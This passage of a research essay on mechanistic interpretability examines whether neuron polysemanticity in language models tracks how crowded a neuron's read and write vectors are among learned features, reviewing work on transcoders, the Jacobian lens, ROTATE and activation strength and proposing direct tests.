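A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature has a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to, as a neuron does. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are near-copies of neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if both of its directions had a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the transcoder) with those of the same neuron. They treated the positive and negative poles of a gated neuron as separate units.

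Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Features that copied neurons were usually a small share of the total but fired, on average, more than ten times as often as the others. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up between 58% and 83% of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model. Copies were much rarer in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic and so less useful to copy, which would agree with Gurnee and colleagues.

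The copied neurons may still be polysemantic, even though researchers use transcoders to find features with a single meaning. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer whose output is a sum over neurons, and copying a neuron is an efficient way to do that however many meanings the neuron has. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the larger transcoders had copies of 93% of the neurons, so having a copy hardly distinguishes one neuron from another.

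The copies in that layer also fired only about a third as often as the neurons, so a copy may capture just part of what its neuron does. In tests, the text that activated neurons was about as coherent as the text that activated transcoder features at the strongest activations, but less coherent across the full range.

Gemma 3 4B provides a more direct example of mixing. When it translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, and none was specific to the colour. The transcoder had cleaner "red" features, each combining two to four neurons. This suggests that at least some neurons really are mixed and that the transcoder can sometimes separate their meanings.

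Shabalin and Piotrowski's results matter for measuring crowding, although they did not measure it themselves. If the dictionary contains a copy of a neuron, that copy is the neuron's nearest neighbour. In one of the Gemma transcoders, copied neurons had 2.5 copies on average, often one for each pole. A crowding score based on that dictionary would partly measure how many times the transcoder copied each neuron. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream just before the layer should largely avoid this problem, because the layer's neurons have not yet written anything there.

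Some learned features may also be weak evidence about the model. In one type of transcoder, features that weren't copies of neurons stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would have a cosine near zero. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about a million features twice, only about 22,000 features appeared in both runs, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons.

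A careful study would report crowding with and without the features that depend on the starting weights. These features add neighbours in arbitrary places, but Lim and colleagues' results imply that excluding them would remove isolated features more often than crowded ones, making sparse regions look even emptier.

### Counting features per neuron

The most obvious way to measure a neuron's polysemanticity is to count the learned features that involve it. Gong, Lai and Song (2025) did this for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, using autoencoders with 32,768 features. They first grouped features with similar written explanations, so that features for different breeds of dog would count as one. They then counted the groups connected to each neuron with a strength above 0.2.

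On average, fewer than 5% of the neurons in a layer counted as polysemantic. Of the neurons with at least one strong connection, more than a third were connected to only one or two groups, while a few were connected to more than 500. The 5% figure depends heavily on the method, because Gong and colleagues considered only the three most strongly connected neurons for each group. A neuron that contributes to many groups but is never among the top three would have a count of zero.

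Changing the activations of neurons with higher counts generally affected the model's output more. Neurons with more than 500 groups were a partial exception, because silencing them had little effect but amplifying them had a very large one. The count is therefore related to a neuron's influence, but this doesn't show that the neuron responds to that many unrelated things, since large activations could also make a neuron influential.

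The count can't be used to test the location claim, because it is itself a measure of crowding. Ignore the grouping for simplicity, and suppose that a feature's connection to a neuron is the cosine between their directions. If n is the neuron's direction and dⱼ is the direction of feature j, the two scores are

count = number of features with |n · dⱼ| > 0.2

crowding = Σⱼ (n · dⱼ)².

Each feature in the count adds at least 0.04 to the crowding score, so a neuron with 500 features must have a crowding score of at least 20. The count and the crowding score therefore tend to rise together in any network.

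The two scores would correlate even without a network. With random neuron and feature directions in 512 dimensions, and the cutoff lowered to 0.1 so that chance overlaps count, their correlation is about 0.65. Someone who computed both scores from a real dictionary could easily mistake a correlation like this for evidence that crowding causes polysemanticity.

Grouping features by their explanations prevents near-duplicates from inflating the count, but it doesn't solve the problem because the count is still based on the same cosines.

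The earlier pentagon neuron with a bias of −0.35 shows how the count can be wrong. When the features occur one at a time, the neuron responds to only one of them, but its cosine with each of the five exceeds 0.2 in absolute value, so the count would be five. The count ignores the bias, as well as how often and how strongly each feature is active.

A count of nearby features is still useful as a measure of crowding. The polysemanticity score just has to come from somewhere else.

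### A direct test

A direct test needs no new methods, only a combination of existing ones:

1. Choose one layer of a trained model, and train several autoencoders on the residual stream at the point where the layer reads it, with different random seeds.
2. Compute the crowding around each neuron's read vector, with both the sum of squared cosines, which comes from the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues, and the nearest-neighbour measure.
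3. Score each neuron's polysemanticity from the inputs that activate it, using an encoder unrelated to the model. Besides the scores described earlier, one could use the one in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which splits a neuron's examples into two clusters and measures how much their meanings diverge.
4. Compute the correlation between crowding and polysemanticity across the neurons in the layer, with and without controls for firing frequency, the length of the read vector and the bias.
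5. Rotate the dictionary at random many times, and recompute the crowding and the correlation each time.
6. Repeat everything in other layers and models, without pooling their neurons.

Applying the polysemanticity score to random directions in the space of hidden activations would also help. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the inputs that most activated random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those that most activated trained neurons. If neurons and random directions score similarly, the score may be measuring regularities in the text.

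There should be enough neurons to test for a correlation. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer, and if they were independent, most chance correlations would fall between −0.04 and 0.04. The earlier example with an unreliable score had a correlation of 0.32, which would be easy to detect even with a few hundred neurons.

#### What to control for

The length of the read vector affects when a neuron fires, but cosines don't measure it. A ReLU neuron fires when r · x + b is above zero, so the cosine between r and x has to exceed −b/(|r||x|). Layer normalisation keeps |x| roughly constant. If two neurons both have a bias of −1 and one has a read vector twice as long, that neuron can fire at half the cosine the other requires, so it will respond to more features even if its surroundings are equally crowded.

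Firing frequency matters because a neuron that fires more often has more varied inputs to compare. But controlling for it could hide a real effect. If crowding makes a neuron fire for the wrong features, the neuron fires more often, so comparing only neurons that fire equally often would remove part of the effect being tested. The same problem arises with the bias, which training may make more negative in crowded regions. The best approach is to report the correlation with and without these controls and to treat a large difference as a finding in its own right.

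#### What the rotation can rule out

A random rotation preserves the angles between features but destroys their relation to the neurons. If the location claim is true, the real correlation should be higher than almost all the correlations from rotated dictionaries. The rotation also reveals circular scores, because two scores that both come from the dictionary will still be correlated when both are recomputed after each rotation.

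However, a full rotation destroys more than the local crowding. The residual stream may vary much more along some directions than others, and both the features and the read vectors may be concentrated along those directions. Neurons that read from them could be more polysemantic because of the high variance rather than the crowding. A stricter version would rotate the dictionary only among directions with similar variance, which would change the features' positions relative to individual neurons without moving them to directions with much higher or lower variance.

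| Result within a layer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The correlation is higher than with either kind of rotation, and remains after the controls | Crowding around the read vector predicts polysemanticity |
| The correlation is higher than with full rotations, but not with the stricter ones | Polysemantic neurons read from busy parts of the stream, and local crowding adds little |
| The correlation disappears only after controlling for firing frequency or bias | Crowding may act through these, or they may explain both scores |
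| There is no correlation, although both scores are reliable | The location claim is probably false for the read side of this layer |
| The correlation is negative | Clean neurons tend to be in denser regions |

#### From correlation to cause

A positive correlation wouldn't show that crowding is the cause. For plain neurons, one could look more closely at how the mixed responses arise. The autoencoder expresses the stream as a sum of features, so the neuron's input is approximately

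f₁(r · d₁) + f₂(r · d₂) + … + b

where fⱼ is the strength of feature j. For each unrelated group of inputs that activates a neuron, this gives the contribution of every feature. If the location claim is right, a few features close to the read vector should account for most of the response. If the response is instead the sum of hundreds of tiny overlaps, the density of features near the neuron matters much less.

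A few large contributions to a neuron would not be enough to show that crowding made it polysemantic, because a neuron halfway between two perpendicular features also gets a large contribution from each. One would have to check the angles between the contributing features too. Crowding is a plausible cause if the angles are small, but if the features are nearly perpendicular, the neuron is polysemantic because of the direction it reads from rather than crowding.

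## Whether a neuron reads from and writes to the same kind of region

The single-region claim fails if neurons read from one kind of region in feature space and write to another. Such a neuron is easy to construct in the earlier toy space, where five features form a pentagon in the first two coordinates and a sixth lies alone on the third axis. A neuron with r = (0, 0, 1) and w = (1, 0, 0) fires when the lone feature is on and adds to the first pentagon feature. By the sum of squared cosines, its crowding is 1 on the read side and 2.5 on the write side.

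### Why the two sides can differ

The read and write vectors are separate sets of weights, and the architecture doesn't require them to be similar. Training connects them only loosely. Let q be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after the layer, so that −q is the change to the stream that would reduce the loss fastest. For a plain neuron and a single input x, gradient descent changes the two vectors in proportion to

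change in w: −a q

change in r: −(q · w) σ′ x

where a is the activation and σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The write vector therefore accumulates changes that would have helped later layers, while the read vector accumulates stream vectors that earlier layers produced. The write vector enters the update for r only through q · w. That is a single number, so it can affect the size and sign of the update but not the line along which r moves.

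The two sides could still be equally crowded, since later layers mostly use features that earlier layers wrote. But mixing probably does more harm on the write side. A neuron's threshold can block weak interference before the neuron fires, but nothing filters the write vector. If w lies halfway between two unrelated features, the neuron adds both every time it fires, and other neurons have to cancel the unwanted one. Training might therefore leave more mixing in read vectors than in write vectors.

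### How similar the vectors are

Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. All 12 use gated neurons, which read with two vectors, a gate vector g and a linear vector u. Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons into six classes by the cosines between g, u and w, treating a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly zero. The last column of the table gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B.

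| Class | cos(u, w) | cos(g, w), ignoring sign | What the neuron does | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds more of the direction it detects | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Does the same, but only if a separate gate condition holds | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Reduces the direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Does the same, but only if a separate gate condition holds | 3.5% |
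| Proportional change | Near zero | Above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the linear input | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Below 0.5 | Writes in a direction unlike either read vector | 54.6% |

In Llama-3.2-3B, three quarters of the neurons have orthogonal output. The share falls to about half in layers 7 to 11, where conditional enrichment is common. All 12 models show a similar pattern across layers. The median cosine between u and w is positive in the early layers and negative by the end, and depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers. This pattern may be specific to gated neurons, because earlier work on GPT-2 found depletion neurons mostly in early layers.

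The classes make the neurons look more distinct than they are. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, like that of OLMo-7B, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 counts as orthogonal output, although that is almost 20 standard deviations from zero. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero, and many of the orthogonal-output neurons belonged to clusters centred above or below it. They also found very few cosines close to 1 or −1. Many neurons therefore write to a direction that partly overlaps with the one they read from.

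Some early neurons in OLMo-7B seem to illustrate this. One fires on "Thailand" and has a write vector close to the tokens for Thailand, Buddha and Buddhist. Another fires on "Ireland", and the negative side of its write vector is close to "UK" and "London". These examples come from quick inspections of neurons that looked interesting. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons help with the first step of recalling a fact, in which the model adds related information about the subject, but they had not yet tested this by switching the neurons off.

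### What a cosine implies about crowding

A cosine between r and w compares the two vectors with each other, whereas crowding compares each vector with the features around it. If the cosine is 1, the vectors have the same surroundings. A cosine of 0.5 or 0.6 guarantees much less. For the sum of squared cosines, the largest possible difference is

|crowding(r) − crowding(w)| ≤ (C_max − C_min) √(1 − c²)

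where c is the cosine between r and w, and C_max and C_min are the crowding of the most and least crowded directions in the space. In the toy space these are 2.5 and 1. With c = 0.9, the two sides can differ by up to 0.65. With c = 0.5, the threshold for enrichment, they can differ by 1.3 out of a possible 1.5. An enrichment neuron could therefore read from a fairly empty region and write to a fairly dense one.

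A cosine of zero doesn't imply that the crowding differs, either. Two perpendicular directions in the plane of the pentagon both score 2.5. A neuron could also read from one pentagon and write to another in a perpendicular plane. This neuron would violate the strict single-region claim but satisfy the looser one, which requires only equal crowding. The large number of orthogonal-output neurons is therefore evidence against the strict claim but little evidence for or against the looser one.

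Negative cosines affect the two crowding formulas differently. If w points opposite to r, the sum of squared cosines is the same for both. The nearest-neighbour measure with signed cosines can change, because the direction opposite one spoke of the pentagon lies midway between two others. In that case, the mean cosine with the nearest two features is 0.65 along the spoke and 0.81 opposite it. So the shift towards negative cosines in late layers could make w and r look different by the nearest-neighbour measure but identical by the sum of squared cosines.

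Gated neurons complicate the comparison because they have two read vectors, g and u. These are nearly perpendicular in most gated neurons, so one may lie in a more crowded region than the other. Perpendicular vectors can still detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, if g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), a concept along (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with both. The neuron fires positively on only a quarter of the plane, rather than the half it would if both vectors were (1, 0), so it detects the concept more precisely.

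One double-checking neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "there" when the stream contains something like "here" or "therein". Its write vector has a cosine of −0.41 with g and 0.07 with u, so it counts as orthogonal output even though its input and output are closely related in meaning. For this reason, Gerstner and Schütze warn against treating cosines as a measure of semantic similarity.

Another of their case studies, of a depletion neuron in the last layer, is more relevant to crowding. The neuron reduces the direction for "again", but its strongest negative activations are on text with no obvious connection to the word. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the stream sometimes points away from "again" by accident, because there are more concepts than dimensions, and that the neuron corrects this. If so, the neuron reads interference in a crowded region and writes to the same region to remove it.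 Its inputs would look unrelated because of crowding, as the location claim predicts. But this is a guess about one neuron, which they chose because it seemed likely to be interpretable.

### What write vectors contribute to the output

Testing whether a neuron's effects are as mixed as its inputs requires a way to interpret its write vector, w. The simplest method is the logit lens, which compares w with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), this method assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Later layers may change that direction.

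The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, takes the later layers into account. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final stream changes when one slightly changes each coordinate at an earlier layer. The J-lens averages these matrices over many texts and token positions to get a single matrix J for each layer. If oₜ is the output vector for token t, then the write vector's score for that token is

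score = oₜ · (Jw).

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, a neuron writes w = (1, 0), and the output vector for "John" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives a score of 0. If later layers add 0.8 times the first coordinate to the second, Jw is (1, 0.8) and the J-lens gives a score of 0.8. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that the J-lens reduces to the logit lens when J is the identity matrix.

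Comparing w with Jᵀoₜ, the J-lens vector for the token, gives the same score. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by these scores and also rebuilds a direction from a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. The two methods can give quite different results. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, a concept's score and its weight in the rebuilt activation had a rank correlation of only 0.24, and the weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of the activations.

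In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use the J-lens to study what neurons contribute to a model's output. They test their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

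If this holds generally, neurons are much less polysemantic in what they write than in what they respond to, and the location claim has little to explain on the write side. The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't directly show how many neurons have mixed write vectors. If about 1% of neurons did, that would be only about 140 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

The finding suggests that write vectors are usually not aimed between unrelated features, but it does not show that they avoid crowded regions. Suppose each spoke of the pentagon represents one token and later layers leave the stream unchanged. A neuron that writes along the first spoke has a score of 1 for its own token, 0.31 for each of the two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two, so one token clearly leads its list of top tokens. A neuron that writes midway between two spokes has a score of 0.81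 for both of the nearest tokens, so it seems to contribute two concepts. Both neurons have a crowding score of 2.5, even though only the second is aimed between features.

The J-lens is also likely to miss some mixing. It averages over texts, so it can hide an effect that occurs only in certain contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some token positions corrupts the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Even with a good average, the lens describes a direction only in terms of tokens, and many concepts take several tokens to express.

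The J-lens's reliability also depends on the layer. Barez and colleagues note that its readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, and noisy in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the most mixed neurons in early layers, so the J-lens is least reliable where we would most like to check whether neurons' outputs are mixed too.

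Practical tests provide some independent support for clean write vectors. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they write. Adding the neurons' write vectors to the stream steered a model about as well as trained steering methods did. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results are consistent with a cleaner write side, but steering and detection are different tasks, the neurons were compared with different methods on each, and they were not a random sample.

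### One token with two meanings

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so through negative activations, so the relevant direction is −w. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

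Most of the scores described earlier would class this neuron as polysemantic, because its inputs are about software and scripture. But it has one function when judged by its effect on the next token. Whether it contributes one concept or two depends on whether "John" is a single concept when it refers to different people or things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, note more generally that the label "polysemantic" depends on what one counts as a single concept, and they prefer to classify neurons by the computations they take part in. In the Qwen model they studied, most neurons had either one such role or one that was far more important than the rest.

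Treating "John" as one concept is reasonable for predicting the next token, because the model has to produce the same token whichever John is meant. The J-lens can't show whether the model also distinguishes between people named John, because it assigns only one vector to the token "John". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) similarly cautions that a token's direction is only a proxy for the concept the token names.

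A better test would use prompts in which the model needs to identify John but not say his name. For example, a prompt could ask for the brother of the Gospel's traditional author, which should produce "James". If the neuron fires and switching it off makes the correct answer less likely, its output matters for more than saying "John". The next step would be to move its contribution from the Gospel prompt into a prompt about the password cracker. If later layers use the same vector to recall different facts in the two prompts, the information that distinguishes the two Johns must come from elsewhere in the residual stream.

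The answer also affects how to measure crowding. A dictionary might contain separate features for the apostle, the software and the word "John", all close to −w. As with feature splitting, the write side looks crowded only if one counts these features separately.

### Splitting a write vector into parts

A method called ROTATE seems to give a very different picture of write vectors. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use it to split a neuron's weights into "vocabulary channels", each of which strongly favours or suppresses a small set of tokens. For a weight vector w, it works as follows:

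1. Reflect w into a new vector v of the same length, choosing the reflection so that v affects a few tokens much more than the rest. A penalty discourages v from moving too far from w.
2. Record v as a channel, and mask the tokens that it affects most.
3. Repeat the search with the remaining tokens, up to 50 times.

Avrahamy and colleagues applied this to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fifty channels were enough to rebuild the original vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.95. When they repeated the search from different random starting points, the matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

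The channels for two of their neurons show how the read and write sides can differ:

| Neuron | Gate vector | Linear vector | Write vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18, neuron 6528 | Riding, platforms, schools | Riding, animals, the word fragment "gl" | Riding, parenting, mechanics |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18, neuron 496 | Instructions, acceptance, charges | Instructions, loyalty, control | Following, orders, submission |

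The Llama neuron's write vector has a clear theme close to what the neuron reads. The Gemma neuron reads and writes directions related to riding, but the rest of its write vector concerns other things. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that all of a write vector's channels contribute whenever the neuron fires. If the riding, parenting and mechanics channels all have substantial effects, the Gemma neuron seems to be a clear exception to Shone and Dunlap's finding.

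Avrahamy and colleagues chose the number of channels, 50, in advance and say they did not try to estimate how polysemantic each neuron is. After the search finds the tokens for a neuron's main concept, it masks them and looks for something else, so it would produce further channels even for a neuron with one clean meaning. The 50 channels therefore don't mean that a typical neuron writes 50 concepts.

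Many of the channels may also have little effect on the output. For 20 neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues checked how the original gate vector ranked each channel's top tokens. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for random tokens. They take this as evidence that the method finds content that a direct comparison with the vocabulary misses. But it also suggests that the original vector hardly favours many of these tokens, because the contributions of different channels cancel out. Repeating the check on write vectors would show whether the same is true of what neurons write.

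Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether the write channels have separate effects. They inserted a write vector into the model in place of a token's embedding and had the model generate text. Removing one channel from the vector reduced the share of generated tokens belonging to that channel by 87% to 90% on average. Removing a different channel increased that share by 14% to 24%, with a wide spread. This is good evidence that the channels correspond to separable information in the weights.

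The experiment is weaker evidence about what the neuron does in normal use. Write vectors are much shorter than token embeddings, so the experiment multiplied them by up to 400 and inserted them at the bottom of the model. An ordinary activation adds a much smaller amount at the neuron's own layer. A channel could be readable after this amplification and still contribute almost nothing to the model's usual output.

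ROTATE and the J-lens also define a neuron's output differently. ROTATE compares weights directly with the output vocabulary, as the logit lens does, whereas the J-lens estimates the neuron's effect after the later layers have acted. Shone and Dunlap count only unrelated concepts, so they would probably count channels for following, orders and submission as one. The results are compatible with write vectors that usually have one main effect and many smaller components. The J-lens result is more relevant to what neurons normally contribute, but the ROTATE examples are a reason not to assume that every write vector corresponds to only one concept.

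One could compare the methods on the same write vectors by taking a typical activation of each neuron, removing one channel at a time at the neuron's own layer, and measuring the change in the model's output. Running ROTATE on random vectors of the same length would show how many apparently meaningful channels it finds by chance. The two results agree if most neurons have only one channel with a sizeable effect, but the estimate of 1% is too low if many have several unrelated ones.

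### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures whether a neuron's read and write vectors lie in equally crowded regions. Gerstner and Schütze compare the vectors with each other, Shone and Dunlap interpret the write side, and Avrahamy and colleagues split both sides into parts. The direct test is to compute crowding at both vectors for every neuron in a layer and correlate the two scores.

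The first decision is which feature directions to use. The read vector responds to features in the stream before the layer, so an autoencoder trained there suits the read side. The write vector affects the stream after the layer, but an autoencoder trained there might learn features that are near-copies of write vectors, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found for transcoders. Using the earlier autoencoder for both sides avoids this problem but can miss features that the layer creates. If write vectors keep roughly the same meaning across layers, as Shone and Dunlap report, the two choices should often give similar scores.

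J-lens vectors are another option for the write side, because they represent what later layers respond to. But their number depends on the vocabulary. For Gemma-2-2B, with 256,000 tokens, the average sum of squared cosines would be about 111, so one would have to divide each score by its average, as with dictionaries of different sizes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds that angles between J-lens vectors stay the same only under rotations and uniform rescaling, so the earlier caution about measuring closeness by angles applies too.

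Gated neurons need two correlations, one between g and w and one between u and w. If the model's normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, one should apply those factors to the read vectors before computing the correlations, so that the read and write vectors are both in the coordinates of the residual stream.

The basic baseline is to match each neuron's read score with the write score of a random neuron from the same layer, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. A layer has enough neurons for even a weak relationship to stand out.

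A result above this baseline would not be enough, because many neurons write partly along the direction they read. Suppose the cosine between r and w is c, and the rest of w points in a random direction perpendicular to r. If the read vector's crowding exceeds the average by some amount, the write vector's crowding will, on average, exceed it by about c² times that amount. This is 36% of the amount when c = 0.6 and 4% when c = 0.2. A layer full of enrichment neurons would therefore show a correlation between read and write crowding even if training did nothing else to match them.

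A stricter baseline would keep each neuron's cosine between r and w but take the perpendicular part of w from another neuron in the layer. If the real correlation is clearly higher than the baseline correlation, neurons tend to connect similarly crowded regions for some reason beyond the overlap of their own vectors. If the two correlations are about the same, the overlap is enough to explain the real one.

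Even a high correlation between read and write scores would not establish the looser single-region claim, because the write side could be consistently more crowded than the read side. For example, if every neuron's write score were twice its read score, the correlation would be 1, but no neuron would have a single level of crowding. Testing the claim therefore also requires comparing the scores themselves.

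A low correlation could reflect noisy measurements, so one would first have to retrain the autoencoders with different seeds to check how reliable each score is. If both scores are reliable, a correlation near zero would be strong evidence against the single-region claim in that layer.

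## Whether the answer changes with how strongly a neuron fires

A neuron's read vector is the same for every input, but the features that can activate the neuron depend on the activation strength being considered. Suppose the read vector has length 1, there is no bias, and no feature is ever stronger than 1. A feature then needs a cosine of at least 0.8 with the read vector to produce an activation of 0.8 by itself, but a cosine of 0.1 is enough for an activation of 0.1. A neuron could therefore respond to one feature when it fires strongly and to dozens when it fires weakly. The strict single-region claim would then fail, because different neighbours would matter at different strengths.

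### What the geometry allows

The earlier ReLU neuron reads along one spoke of the pentagon with no bias. If every active feature has strength 1, the two neighbouring features together can't raise its activation above 0.62, so a stronger activation means the neuron's own feature is on. A weaker activation could come from its own feature or from either neighbour.

Looking only at strong activations removes the effect of crowding for a neuron that points at a feature, but not for one that points midway between two adjacent features. Either feature alone gives the midway neuron an activation of 0.81, and both together give it 1.62, so its strongest activations are as mixed as its weaker ones. The two neurons differ in this way even though they are equally crowded by the sum of squared cosines.

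Geometry also limits how different two strongly activating inputs can be. If two stream vectors each have a cosine of c with the read vector, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.95 this is 0.81, so the two inputs must be similar. For c = 0.3 it is −0.82, which barely constrains them. The limit guarantees a positive cosine only when c is above 0.71. Even a neuron's strongest inputs may fall short of that, because a token's stream vector combines many features unrelated to the neuron. Strong activations can therefore be cleaner, but the limit doesn't guarantee it.

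### How much the weak activations matter

Mixed responses at low strength would matter less if they had little effect on the model's output. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

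*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a follow-up by the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026), describes the procedure. For each token in each layer, the test keeps the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't change the shared expert, an extra one that processes every token. Counting the shared expert's neurons, the test keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

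The same follow-up measured the share of neurons that 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, where every neuron in a layer processes every token, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. Most activations do seem dispensable in these models, but the 92.2% figure comes from one favourable case.

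This test compares different neurons on the same token, so it doesn't directly show that each neuron's own weak activations are unimportant. If neuron A usually has activations between 5 and 10 and neuron B never exceeds 1, the test keeps A's weakest activations and removes B's strongest. In a separate, more relevant finding, Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect on later parts of the model when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd.

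Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, seem to contradict this. They found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs. The results could differ because Oikarinen and Weng evaluated their explanations on image models, or because their "highest range" covers a different share of inputs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 0.1% of inputs, 4 on another 2.9% and 0.05 on the rest, and its effect is proportional to its activation. The top 0.1% of inputs then produce about 6% of the total effect, while the top 3% produce about 72%.

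Other work on image models supports using the full range of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sorted each neuron's activations into ranges and found a logical formula of concepts for each range. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that builds on this method, reports tests that masked one range at a time and concludes that the networks use activations of all sizes. However, some ranges had no link to any specific behaviour and mattered less than the others.

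Weak activations can also be varied without being unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says that including weaker activations tends to add related things like these, and that the share of neurons with a single job depends heavily on how weak an activation one counts.

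### Grouping activations by their role

To find a neuron's computational roles, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive an activation and which later neurons use the neuron's output. These connections form a subcircuit. The researchers then cluster the neuron's subcircuits and call each cluster a mode.

Suppose a neuron fires in passages about rivers and in passages about loans. If earlier neurons that detect the word "bank" drive it in both, and the same later neurons use its output, the two topics belong to one mode. They belong to separate modes if both the neurons that drive it and the neurons that use its output differ between topics. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel is harder to classify. Different neurons probably drive it in the two cases, but it promotes the same token, so the number of modes depends on how much weight the clustering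 gives to the neuron's inputs and outputs.

Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one, and the rest had only a few modes that mattered. A neuron counts as simple here even if it has a second meaning, as long as that meaning has little influence. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Ignoring the rare mode is reasonable when describing the model's average behaviour, but less so when explaining what the neuron does in a text about tornadoes.

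AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues scored in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish activating passages from random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the predictions replaced the real ones. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo.
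- **Input synthesis.** The judge wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are good results, but the neurons could still have secondary meanings. If half the test passages activate the neuron, a description that covers 90% of those passages and produces no false positives scores 95% on detection. A description can pass the input synthesis test by identifying just one thing that activates the neuron strongly. Simulation is the most demanding test, because the prediction has to be good enough for the rest of the model to use, but it applies only to strong activations.

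Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, which a short description can cover. They also found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. This is the best evidence so far that a neuron's apparent polysemanticity depends on how strongly it fires, although it comes from one model.

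Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's architecture may also make its neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, which means that much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

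### Different concepts at different strengths

A neuron could also respond to several concepts but at different strengths, so that the size of the activation indicates which concept is present. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, developed a method based on this idea. They collect a neuron's activations on texts labelled with a concept, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assign the concept the range

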